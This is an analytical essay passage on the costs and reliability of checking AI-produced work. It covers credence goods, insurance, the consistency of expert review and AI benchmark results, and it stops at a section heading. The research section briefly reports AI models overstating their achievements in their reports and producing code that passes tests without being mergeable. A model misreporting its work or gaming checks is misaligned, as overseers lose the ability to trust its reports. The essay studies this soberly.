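The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the amount of work either. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe a data scientist who has AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, but checks only the report. Adding another step to such a chain requires no extra checking, as long as the AI is reliable enough. Demirer and colleagues combined descriptions of occupations with records of how people use Anthropic's models, and found that the steps AI performs tend to be next to each other in a job, as they would be if people delegated whole chains.

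Errors add up when an AI does several steps before anyone checks its work. If it gets each of three steps right 95% of the time, it gets all three right only 86% of the time. Whoever checks the final result also has to be able to spot mistakes from earlier steps. A report based on the wrong year's data or a system design based on a misunderstanding of what the company needs may look good.

Sampling reduces the amount of checking needed when work comes in large quantities. A hospital that sends 10,000 letters can have someone read 200 of them, estimate the error rate and decide whether to trust the rest. It can't do this with a one-off project such as a new records system.

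The assumption that checking stays expensive is therefore too strong for work in general. It is most plausible for designs whose consequences take years to appear and are hard to predict from anything observable earlier. But the total cost of checking could rise even as each check gets cheaper. If the price of a check halves and AI produces ten times as much work, checking all of it costs five times as much, and there would have to be enough experts to do it.

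### Not knowing where AI will fail

A company would need fewer reviews if it knew which drafts were likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI gets 5% of designs wrong overall. It fails on 1% of ordinary designs, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and on 41% of unusual ones. If the company can't tell the two kinds apart, its cheapest option is to review every draft, at an average cost of $1,370. If it can tell them apart, it can review only the unusual ones, and the average falls to $713 with no change in the AI's error rate.

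It is often hard to tell good AI output from bad. In The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, the economist Joshua Gans says that all technologies are good at some things and bad at others, but with AI "we don't know which is which". In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), he compares using AI to crossing a river on a bridge. The pylons are tasks the AI has mastered, and the planks between them are its guesses about everything else. The guesses are less reliable when the mastered tasks are further apart, just as a long plank sags more than a short one.

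Suppose the planks alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres long, so an engineer calculates an average of 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long planks, so the plank under their feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the safe limit is an average of 6 metres, the engineer would approve a bridge that the walker should avoid. When Gans places the pylons at random, the gap a user lands in is on average exactly twice the average of all the gaps. A benchmark that weights every gap equally would therefore make the AI look more reliable than its users find it.

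With twice as many pylons, the planks are 1 and 4 metres long, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Similarly, the AI has improved everywhere, but its failures still surprise users. A user who could tell where the AI was reliable would use it only there, and would gain something from even a fairly bad one.

The analogy depends on people bringing the AI the full range of tasks. If they mostly bring tasks like the ones in its training, more of them will fall in the small gaps between training examples. Developers can also find the largest gaps and add training examples there. But people usually call in an architect because something about the project is unusual, so the AI's overall record may be least informative about the designs that reach an expert.

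### The value of what is left

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that the expert's time, so far treated here only as a cost, becomes more valuable as AI takes over the rest of the job. The economist Michael Kremer introduced the O-ring model in 1993, naming it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product.

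Suppose an architect spends 10 hours a week on each of four tasks: interviewing users, choosing a structure, drawing diagrams and writing documentation. The architect achieves a quality of 0.8 out of 1 on each, and the result is worth the product of the four scores, 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. AI then takes over the diagrams and documentation at the same quality. The architect now has 20 hours for each remaining task and raises both to 0.9. The result is worth 0.8² × 0.9² ≈ 0.52, an improvement of 27%, although the AI is no better at its tasks than the architect was. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

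If the AI then improves to 0.99 on its two tasks, good judgement becomes even more valuable. Raising the quality of the architect's choice of structure from 0.9 to 0.95 now adds 0.044 to the result, compared with 0.029 before the AI improved. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when AI automates part of a job, and that forecasts which only add up the tasks AI can do will exaggerate job losses when a job's tasks depend on each other.

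This isn't necessarily good news for everyone in the job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans points out that lawyers who lose 90% of their tasks to AI might do the remaining 10% better and win more clients, or might have less to do, in which case firms would need fewer of them. He also says that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a realistic possibility. The architect's judgement is valuable, which gives the company a reason to pay for it but also gives an AI company a reason to try to automate it.

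### Buying work you can't judge

Patients accept operations whose quality they can't assess, and most people who hire a lawyer can't tell a good contract from a bad one. If people needed to check each result before accepting it, these markets wouldn't exist. So a company might one day accept a system design from AI without checking it, as it now accepts one from an architect.

*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, distinguishes search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect beforehand, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they discover afterwards. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, credence goods, which includes car repairs. A driver whose car works again still doesn't know whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment.

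Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three things that can go wrong. The customer can get too little to solve the problem (undertreatment), get more than they need (overtreatment), or pay for something they didn't get (overcharging). These problems aren't rare. The paper cites a survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. So people buy work they can't judge, and they seem to pay a good deal extra for it.

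Many familiar rules exist to limit this. A warranty discourages undertreatment, because a garage that does too little has to do the job again. Doctors who don't sell medicines have less reason to overprescribe. A driver who asks for the old part back can at least see that the mechanic replaced it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if it is much cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the repair, and if either the customer can confirm which repair the expert did or the expert is liable when a cheap repair fails. The garage can then do best by setting prices that give it no reason to lie, such as prices that earn the same profit on a cheap repair as on an expensive one.

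A company that buys a system design can see what it bought but not whether it needed it, so overtreatment, or being sold more than it needs, is a real danger. Suppose an AI supplier also sells the computing power that the finished system will use. The supplier earns more if its model recommends five services than if it recommends one program. Making the supplier liable for failures wouldn't help, because an unnecessarily elaborate system may work well. Paying a fixed fee to a supplier that sells nothing else would be better.

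Without such arrangements, good suppliers may leave the market. George Akerlof explained why in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose half of all AI suppliers spend $2,000 testing each design thoroughly, and each of their designs is worth $3,000 to a buyer. The other half spend $20 on a design worth $500. Buyers who can't tell the difference will pay no more than the average value, $1,750. The careful suppliers lose money at that price and stop selling, which leaves only the designs worth $500. Catalini and colleagues predict a market like this for AI work if suppliers don't have to pay for their failures. It could be worse than Akerlof's in one respect, because his sellers know which cars are bad, whereas an AI supplier may not know which of its designs are.

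### What AI suppliers can offer

AI suppliers have a clear advantage in building track records. A supplier with thousands of customers might get through the 117 reviews in a day, though no single company would ever need to commission that many. The supplier could publish the results, and every customer would benefit. But a record is useful only if the next task resembles the earlier ones, which Gans's bridge gives reason to doubt. AI companies also replace their models every few months, whereas a surgeon changes little from one year to the next. If flaws in a design take two years to appear, the record will describe a model that nobody sells any more.

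Licensing transfers less well to AI models. A surgeon's licence shows that the surgeon passed examinations, and the threat of losing it is a reason to be careful. AI models do very well in examinations, but SAKE and R2ABench suggest that they are much better at answering questions about architecture than at designing systems. The threat of losing a licence also wouldn't make a model more careful. A regulator could license the supplier instead, or require a licensed architect to sign every design. If the architect reads each design before signing, the company is paying for the $1,200 review again. If the architect relies on the supplier's record instead, the company is in effect buying insurance.

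A buyer who can hold the supplier liable doesn't have to judge anything in advance. *How can we tell good AI from bad?* mentions that in big, high-stakes projects the buyer may be able to sue a wealthy supplier. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports that Catalini expects companies to start selling "liability as a service", in which the customer pays for a result that the supplier guarantees. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) provides some experimental support for liability, using markets for credence goods in which language models acted as both buyers and sellers. In one-off dealings, the buyers didn't trust the sellers at all, and only liability solved the problem. Without liability, people did better than the models. But even with it, about 20% of human buyers stayed away from human sellers.

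A guarantee also helps only as far as a court will enforce it. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about what the customer paid, so a company that paid $20 for a draft could recover only about $20 of a $50,000 loss. If payments fail two years later, the company has to show that the design was at fault, and the supplier can blame the engineers who built it or a change the company made later. To prove its case, the company could need the same kind of expert it was trying to do without.

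Insurance can spread the cost of checking over many customers. If 1% of unreviewed designs fail, the expected loss is $500 per design. An insurer that added 30% for its own costs and profit would charge $650, so an insured draft would cost $670, compared with $1,250 for a draft reviewed by an expert. The insurer still needs to know the failure rate. It could pay experts $1.2 million to review 1,000 designs, and if 10 of them failed, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The review would cost $12 per customer if the insurer spread it over 100,000 customers. Experts would still have to validate the work, but only a sample of it.

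Copies of a model are harder to insure than separate architects because they can all make the same mistake. If 1,000 architects each have a 1% chance of producing a bad design, about 10 will do so, and at $50,000 per bad design the insurer can expect to pay about $500,000. If 1,000 companies use one model that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that ruins every design, the expected loss is also $500,000, but the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $50 million at once. It would have to hold much more capital or exclude such flaws from the policy, even though customers would most want those failures covered.

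Track records and insurance work best for something like the payments company's receipts service, which is similar to what many other companies need and whose flaws show up quickly and visibly. A hospital's records system has few close comparisons, and its flaws may take years to show. Before quoting a price to cover one, an insurer would probably want an experienced architect to read the plan.

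## How reliable expert judgement is as a test

An insurer that pays an architect to review a hospital's plan assumes that the architect can tell a good plan from a bad one. Anyone who expects such work to resist automation because only an expert can approve it assumes the same thing. If experts' approval has little to do with how plans turn out, a model could replace the experts without being a very good judge of plans.

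### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuitions often go right. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed. They conclude that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that something observable now is connected with what happens later. The professional also needs enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn the connection.

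Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. They watch many infants, and blood tests soon show which ones have an infection. Some nurses could recognise an infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

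Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and his hunches came true. Similarly, an architect who always recommends an elaborate design may see it run well every time and never learn that a simple one would have worked too.

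The hospital can't solve this by asking the architect how sure they are, because people can't reliably tell whether a hunch comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in another. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed evidence on many occupations and found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

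Medicine comes closest to meeting the two conditions among the fields that matter most here. Kahneman and Klein rate its environment as fairly regular, and a doctor who treats a throat infection knows within days whether the treatment worked. But a doctor who refers a patient to a specialist may never hear the final diagnosis. Feedback varies even more in law. A lawyer who appears before the same judge every month can learn what persuades that judge. But a lawyer who drafts contracts may never find out whether a clause was enforceable, because the parties never go to court.

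A system architect can test in an afternoon how much traffic a database will bear, but it takes years to learn whether a system was easy to change, and by then the architect may have left. Researchers have found that system designers often decide as Klein's fire commanders did. They think of one plausible option, imagine carrying it out, and look for another only if they find a fault they can't fix. This finding doesn't show how often their decisions are right.

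An architect's record may be too short to show whether their judgement is reliable. Suppose an architect sees ten large designs through to a clear result and seven turn out well. Someone who chose between a good design and a bad one by coin toss each time would do at least that well 17% of the time. Judgement about research directions is even harder to test, because results take years and the projects a funder turns down often never happen.

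### Experts against formulas

When outcomes are known, researchers can compare the accuracy of experts with that of simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies, in which professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, had forecast outcomes such as students' grades or patients' propensity for violence. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, yet were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 and the experts in 8. There was no difference in the other 65, but a formula is much cheaper to use than an expert.

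Expert judgement is unreliable partly because experts are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from the results of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, estimating how much weight that clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's own weights in the same way every time.

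Goldberg's result matters for the argument from training because an AI that imitates an architect's judgements could become a better judge than that architect just by being consistent. But it would also reproduce any mistaken belief the architect holds.

Kahneman and Klein think formulas outperform experts mainly where the clues are weak, and that the formulas are often wrong there too. They don't conclude that experts are incompetent, since people usually learn the clues when these are strong and feedback is quick. A formula also needs a good list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, plenty of similar cases and conditions that don't change too fast. Banks have all of these for personal loans, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers.

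A hospital choosing a records system has almost no similar cases to draw on and no reliable measure of the outcome, so nobody could build a formula for assessing the plan. Comparisons between formulas and experts therefore don't show that a formula would beat an architect at this task. But the same gaps also make it hard for an architect to learn to assess such plans well.

### Two committees, the same papers

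When outcomes take too long to arrive, researchers can at least check whether experts agree with each other. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tested this twice. In 2014 its programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) later revisited this experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, without telling the committees about it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

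| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers the committees disagreed on | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but if NeurIPS had run its review again with different people, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing early reviews, and the 2021 disagreement rate counts these as rejected by both committees. Without them, the rate would be about 27%. But some decisions were close, and the rate falls to 16% if near misses count as agreement.

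The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee in each pair chose papers for special presentation, 29 in total, and the other committees chose 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists. Choosing a few research projects from a large field is a similar task.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. I'd be cautious about the claim that they were bad at identifying good papers, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations are a rough proxy for quality.

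Reviewers may disagree partly because a paper has no single quality to measure. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time, although they presumably knew the work better than any reviewer.

These experiments are a reason to be cautious about expert review in general, but they don't measure how often architects would agree. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so its reviewers have to choose between decent papers. An architect reviewing a payments system has no quota and only has to decide whether the design is good enough.

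### What agreement implies

Under one strong assumption, the rate of agreement between experts reveals how often they are right. Suppose two architects each choose between two designs, each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

A = a² + (1 − a)²

If they do better than chance, solving for a gives

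a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 70% agreement, each architect picks the better design about 82% of the time (a ≈ 0.82). When the two agree, they are right about 95% of the time. A company that consulted three such architects and followed the majority would be right about 91% of the time.

Without the assumption of independence, the same 70% agreement is compatible with much worse judgement. Suppose two architects took the same course and learned to recommend separate services whenever a company expects to grow. They apply this rule in 40% of cases, and it is right half the time. In the other 60% they guess, and agree half the time by chance. They therefore agree on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of cases, but each is right 50% of the time.

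Disagreement between experts is better evidence about their accuracy than agreement is. Whenever two architects choose different designs, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree 30% of the time, they must be wrong at least 15% of the time on average. The rate of agreement therefore limits how accurate experts can be, but a high rate doesn't show that they are accurate. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly because both accept the papers with the most references.

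The NeurIPS scores give some reason to doubt that experts' errors are independent. After adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half the variation in a reviewer's scores to the paper and half to the reviewer's personal opinion. If those opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers' scores would cancel much of the opinion, and the two committees' average scores would have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. The actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, in which case some of their agreement came from the committee rather than the paper. A company that wants an independent second opinion should ask someone with different training who hasn't heard the first.

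### Three parts of an expert's approval

An architect who approves the payments company's design does at least three things. They predict how it will perform, for example that outages will stay below 300 minutes a year. They apply the profession's standards, such as keeping card numbers out of error logs. They also decide, or accept someone else's decision, that the company should prioritise preventing outages over adding payment methods quickly. The architect often gives a single "yes" that covers all three, but AI could take over some of them much sooner than others.

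Predictions can be scored once the outcome is known, so researchers can show that a model has overtaken the experts. The best recent example is a study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. They tested MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. One asks the patient questions, another orders tests and a third challenges the others' conclusions. The panel starts with a short description of the patient and has to request everything else, as a doctor would.

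The researchers used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 cases of patients admitted to hospital by an emergency department. According to the abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the system diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On the emergency cases it scored 80.3%, compared with 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials. Without them, physicians got 22% of the journal cases right. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* adds that Microsoft estimates the tests the system ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

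Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying language model. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, an Italian news report, says that GPT-5 with a short, plain prompt got 78.9% of the journal cases right without the panel. With the newer GPT-5.5, the panel reached almost 87%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They worked alone, and the journal cases would normally go to specialists or a team, none of whom took part. So the study doesn't show that AI beats the experts who would decide such cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that the conversations took place in writing, and that the simulation could generate a result when the file didn't contain one. The emergency patients were all ill enough to be admitted, so the test can't show how often the system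 would find a disease in someone who should go home. It also didn't measure whether patients would have recovered.

Even the answer key depended on expert judgement. Clinicians reviewed the recorded diagnoses for 71 of the emergency cases and corrected 13 of them, or 18%. If the same share of the unreviewed diagnoses were wrong, a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on almost a fifth of them, while a system that made the same mistakes as the records would be marked right. The AI's score could therefore be too high or too low.

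Still, these limits don't easily explain a lead of 33 points on emergency cases. Earlier in 2026, a separate study in *Science* found that o1, an older OpenAI model, outperformed physicians on diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Microsoft plans to test its system alongside doctors treating real patients at a hospital in Boston. If a model can beat generalists by this much in a field with fairly regular patterns and decent feedback, architects have little reason to assume that a model couldn't make better predictions than they do. They are protected for now because few system designs have a recorded outcome to score a model against.

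Professional standards are already partly written down, and people can write down more of them. Researchers questioned the intensive care nurses about particular infants and identified the signs the nurses had been using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. The researchers then used those signs to train new nurses. A model could learn from the same material.

Experts can apply the same written guidance very differently. At NeurIPS in 2021, reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Of the papers that went to two committees, one set of reviewers flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. A model that applied the guidance consistently would be an improvement in one way, but it would have to use a single interpretation, and somebody should decide whether that interpretation is right.

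Deciding what matters to the client is different because it is a choice, and the authority to make it belongs to the client. Even if a model accurately predicted that the payments company's managers would prefer fewer outages to faster changes, the managers might still want to decide for themselves. They might also let the model decide, as they often let an architect decide now. So the need for a human choice may keep a manager in the process but not the architect, who mostly explains what the company would gain and lose.

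### The case for experts

Experts can notice an unusual fact that a formula leaves out. A formula based on a thousand companies might recommend a single program, while the architect has just heard that this company is about to buy a competitor whose systems it will have to connect. Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of real expertise to recognise when a case doesn't fit the usual pattern.

Experts can also see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula picks the better of two designs in 80% of ordinary cases, but always fails in the 2% of cases with some unusual fact. An architect who spots all of those exceptions gains 2 correct decisions per 100 cases. Each time the architect overrides the formula in an ordinary case, there is an 80% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one and a 20% chance of the reverse, for an average loss of 0.6 correct decisions. On average, the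 architect does better than the formula only by overriding it in no more than three ordinary cases per 100 decisions. In Meehl's studies the professionals had more information than the formulas and still usually did worse, so extra facts alone don't guarantee better judgement.

This defence is also weaker against a language model than against a formula with a fixed list of variables. A model can take the planned purchase into account if somebody mentions it, and MAI-DxO can ask questions to find out about it. An expert who walks around the hospital may still see things nobody thought to write down, such as nurses sharing one login because the system takes too long to start. A simulation built from patient files can't test the ability to notice such things.

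Experts can be worth consulting even if they aren't very accurate. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 AI drafts are bad, and an architect judges good and bad drafts correctly 82% of the time. The architect approves 574 of the 700 good drafts and 54 of the 300 bad ones, so about 9% of the approved drafts are bad, compared with 30% of the originals. If the company also requires approval from a second, equally accurate architect whose errors are independent, the share falls to 2%, but the company loses a third of the good drafts.

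Some methods get more out of the same experts with little effort. Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each person takes two minutes to write down why. People can think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and colleagues who have kept their doubts to themselves get a chance to voice them.

An imperfect check can therefore be the best one available, but a person doesn't have to do it. An AI judge that was right only 75% of the time would reduce the share of bad drafts to 12.5%. If its reviews cost a few dollars instead of $1,200, many companies would prefer it for designs where they could tolerate a mistake.

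## How AI performs on work that experts must judge

Experts may be imperfect judges, but their verdicts are often the only way to find out how good AI is at their work. AI mostly scores lower on tests that experts grade than on tests that a program grades, sometimes far lower. But expert-graded tasks also tend to be longer, vaguer and more dependent on background knowledge, so the lower scores alone don't show that AI struggles because the work is hard to check.

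### Time horizons

The best-known measurement of AI on machine-checkable work is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed at METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. AI models attempt the same tasks and a program marks the results. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

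p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people t hours, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, because it is the length at which (t/h)ᵏ falls to a quarter.

Anthropic's Mythos had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives Mythos's 80% horizon as 4 hours, so k is 1. On this curve, Mythos would complete a one-hour task 94% of the time and a 48-hour task 25% of the time.

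METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Mythos's horizon would then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. METR had also run short of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set took people eight hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

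A long time horizon is also weak evidence of how well a model does work unlike the tasks used to measure it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, which leaves less room for open-ended tasks and value judgements. The tasks involve no other people or agents, they rarely require using a limited resource sparingly, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

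### METR's judgement tasks

METR tried to fill some of these gaps in an update published on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that a program can't mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that capabilities are still growing exponentially on some tasks but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

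In one of the new tasks, models had to design an evaluation of AI. METR's researchers, who design such evaluations professionally, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. This result bears on whether AI could replace expert judges, because the model is doing the judging.

The evaluation designs did improve, however. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 now perform "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This improvement and the finding that none of the designs was useful can both be true if a design can reach the bar without being useful. For example, if a design needed 5 points out of 10 to reach the bar and 8 to be useful, models could go from 2 points to 5.5 in a year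 without producing a useful design.

With a pass mark that high, progress doesn't show until models have nearly reached it. The rating is therefore probably more useful for judging the trend, while the count of useful designs is probably more useful for judging what METR could hand over today. A count of zero could also be partly due to chance. If the researchers had scored 20 designs, a model that produced a useful one 14% of the time would still have had a 5% chance of producing none. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

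### Tests and maintainers

Software offers the clearest comparison, because a program and an expert can both check the same work. The expert is usually a maintainer, who looks after a project and decides which changes to merge, or accept into its code.

*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (METR, 2025) compares automated test results with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time but now very old, attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. When METR's staff read the attempts, they found none that a project could have merged unchanged. Attempts that passed every test still needed 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task. Common faults were missing tests, thin documentation and untidy formatting.

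A program could have found some of those faults, such as formatting errors, without an expert. The tests measured part of what the maintainers wanted, and developers could have added checks for some of the rest.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding problems whose flawed tests OpenAI had reported in February. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. An AI whose changes they approved 34% of the time would therefore be doing half as well as the humans. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

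The human-written changes kept METR from blaming AI for disagreements that maintainers have with each other. Few other comparisons between tests and experts include such a control. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the study is better evidence about what tests miss than about how often a maintainer would reject AI's work now.

By then SWE-bench Verified had stopped being useful for comparing the best models. Besides the faulty tests, OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems during training. A score could be too low because tests rejected correct solutions, or too high because the model remembered answers or wrote code that passed the tests but that no maintainer would want.

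Newer benchmarks are designed to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. Cognition, which sells coding agents, launched one called *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Interpreting that score requires knowing how human work would fare under the same grading. If the grading approved 68% of changes by competent developers, as METR's maintainers did, 49.1% would be nearly three-quarters of the human level.

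### Research

Research results can be easy to score even when choosing what to try is hard. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not been exposed to. A program could measure how well each method worked. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models came closer to the human result, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show whether AI has become better at inventing one.

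The models' reports also overstated what they had achieved. Anyone who could rerun the experiments would notice, but a manager who only read the reports would think the research was going well.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may expect others to approach it as they did. Still, at least with the models of mid-2026, the agents could do the part of the project that a program can check but failed at the part that researchers had to judge.

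METR found a different pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real difference. METR also calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the AI would achieve the same improvement. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were better value at larger budgets.

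The contest's maintainer viewed the models more favorably than their timed results suggested. He estimated that the project could in principle use about 70% of their ideas, though many weren't very original. An expert's verdict can therefore be more lenient than a measurement, especially when the expert judges whether an idea is usable and the measurement shows how much it helps. All six models have since been overtaken.

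### Office and freelance work

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is the main exception to the pattern of low scores. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts from the same occupation then compared an AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, which has since been superseded. Because ties count in the AI's favour, an AI as good as the professionals would score slightly above 50%.

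The graders often disagreed. Two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. On this kind of work, replacing the second expert with the automated grader lowered agreement by only 5 points. This doesn't show that the grader was nearly as accurate as an expert, since it may have shared the experts' bias toward well-formatted documents.

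GDPval also makes the professional's job easier than usual by providing written instructions and the necessary files with each task. In practice, an accountant often has to discover that the client has misunderstood the question, or that the figures are in another department's spreadsheet.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for. The projects include animations, architectural drawings and computer games, and took people 29 hours on average. Trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%).

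That score is more than a year old and shouldn't be taken as a measure of what AI can do now. The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is also less informative than it appears. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random, they would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The index can't show whether evaluators agree on good work until agents produce more of it.

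### OpenAI's own tasks

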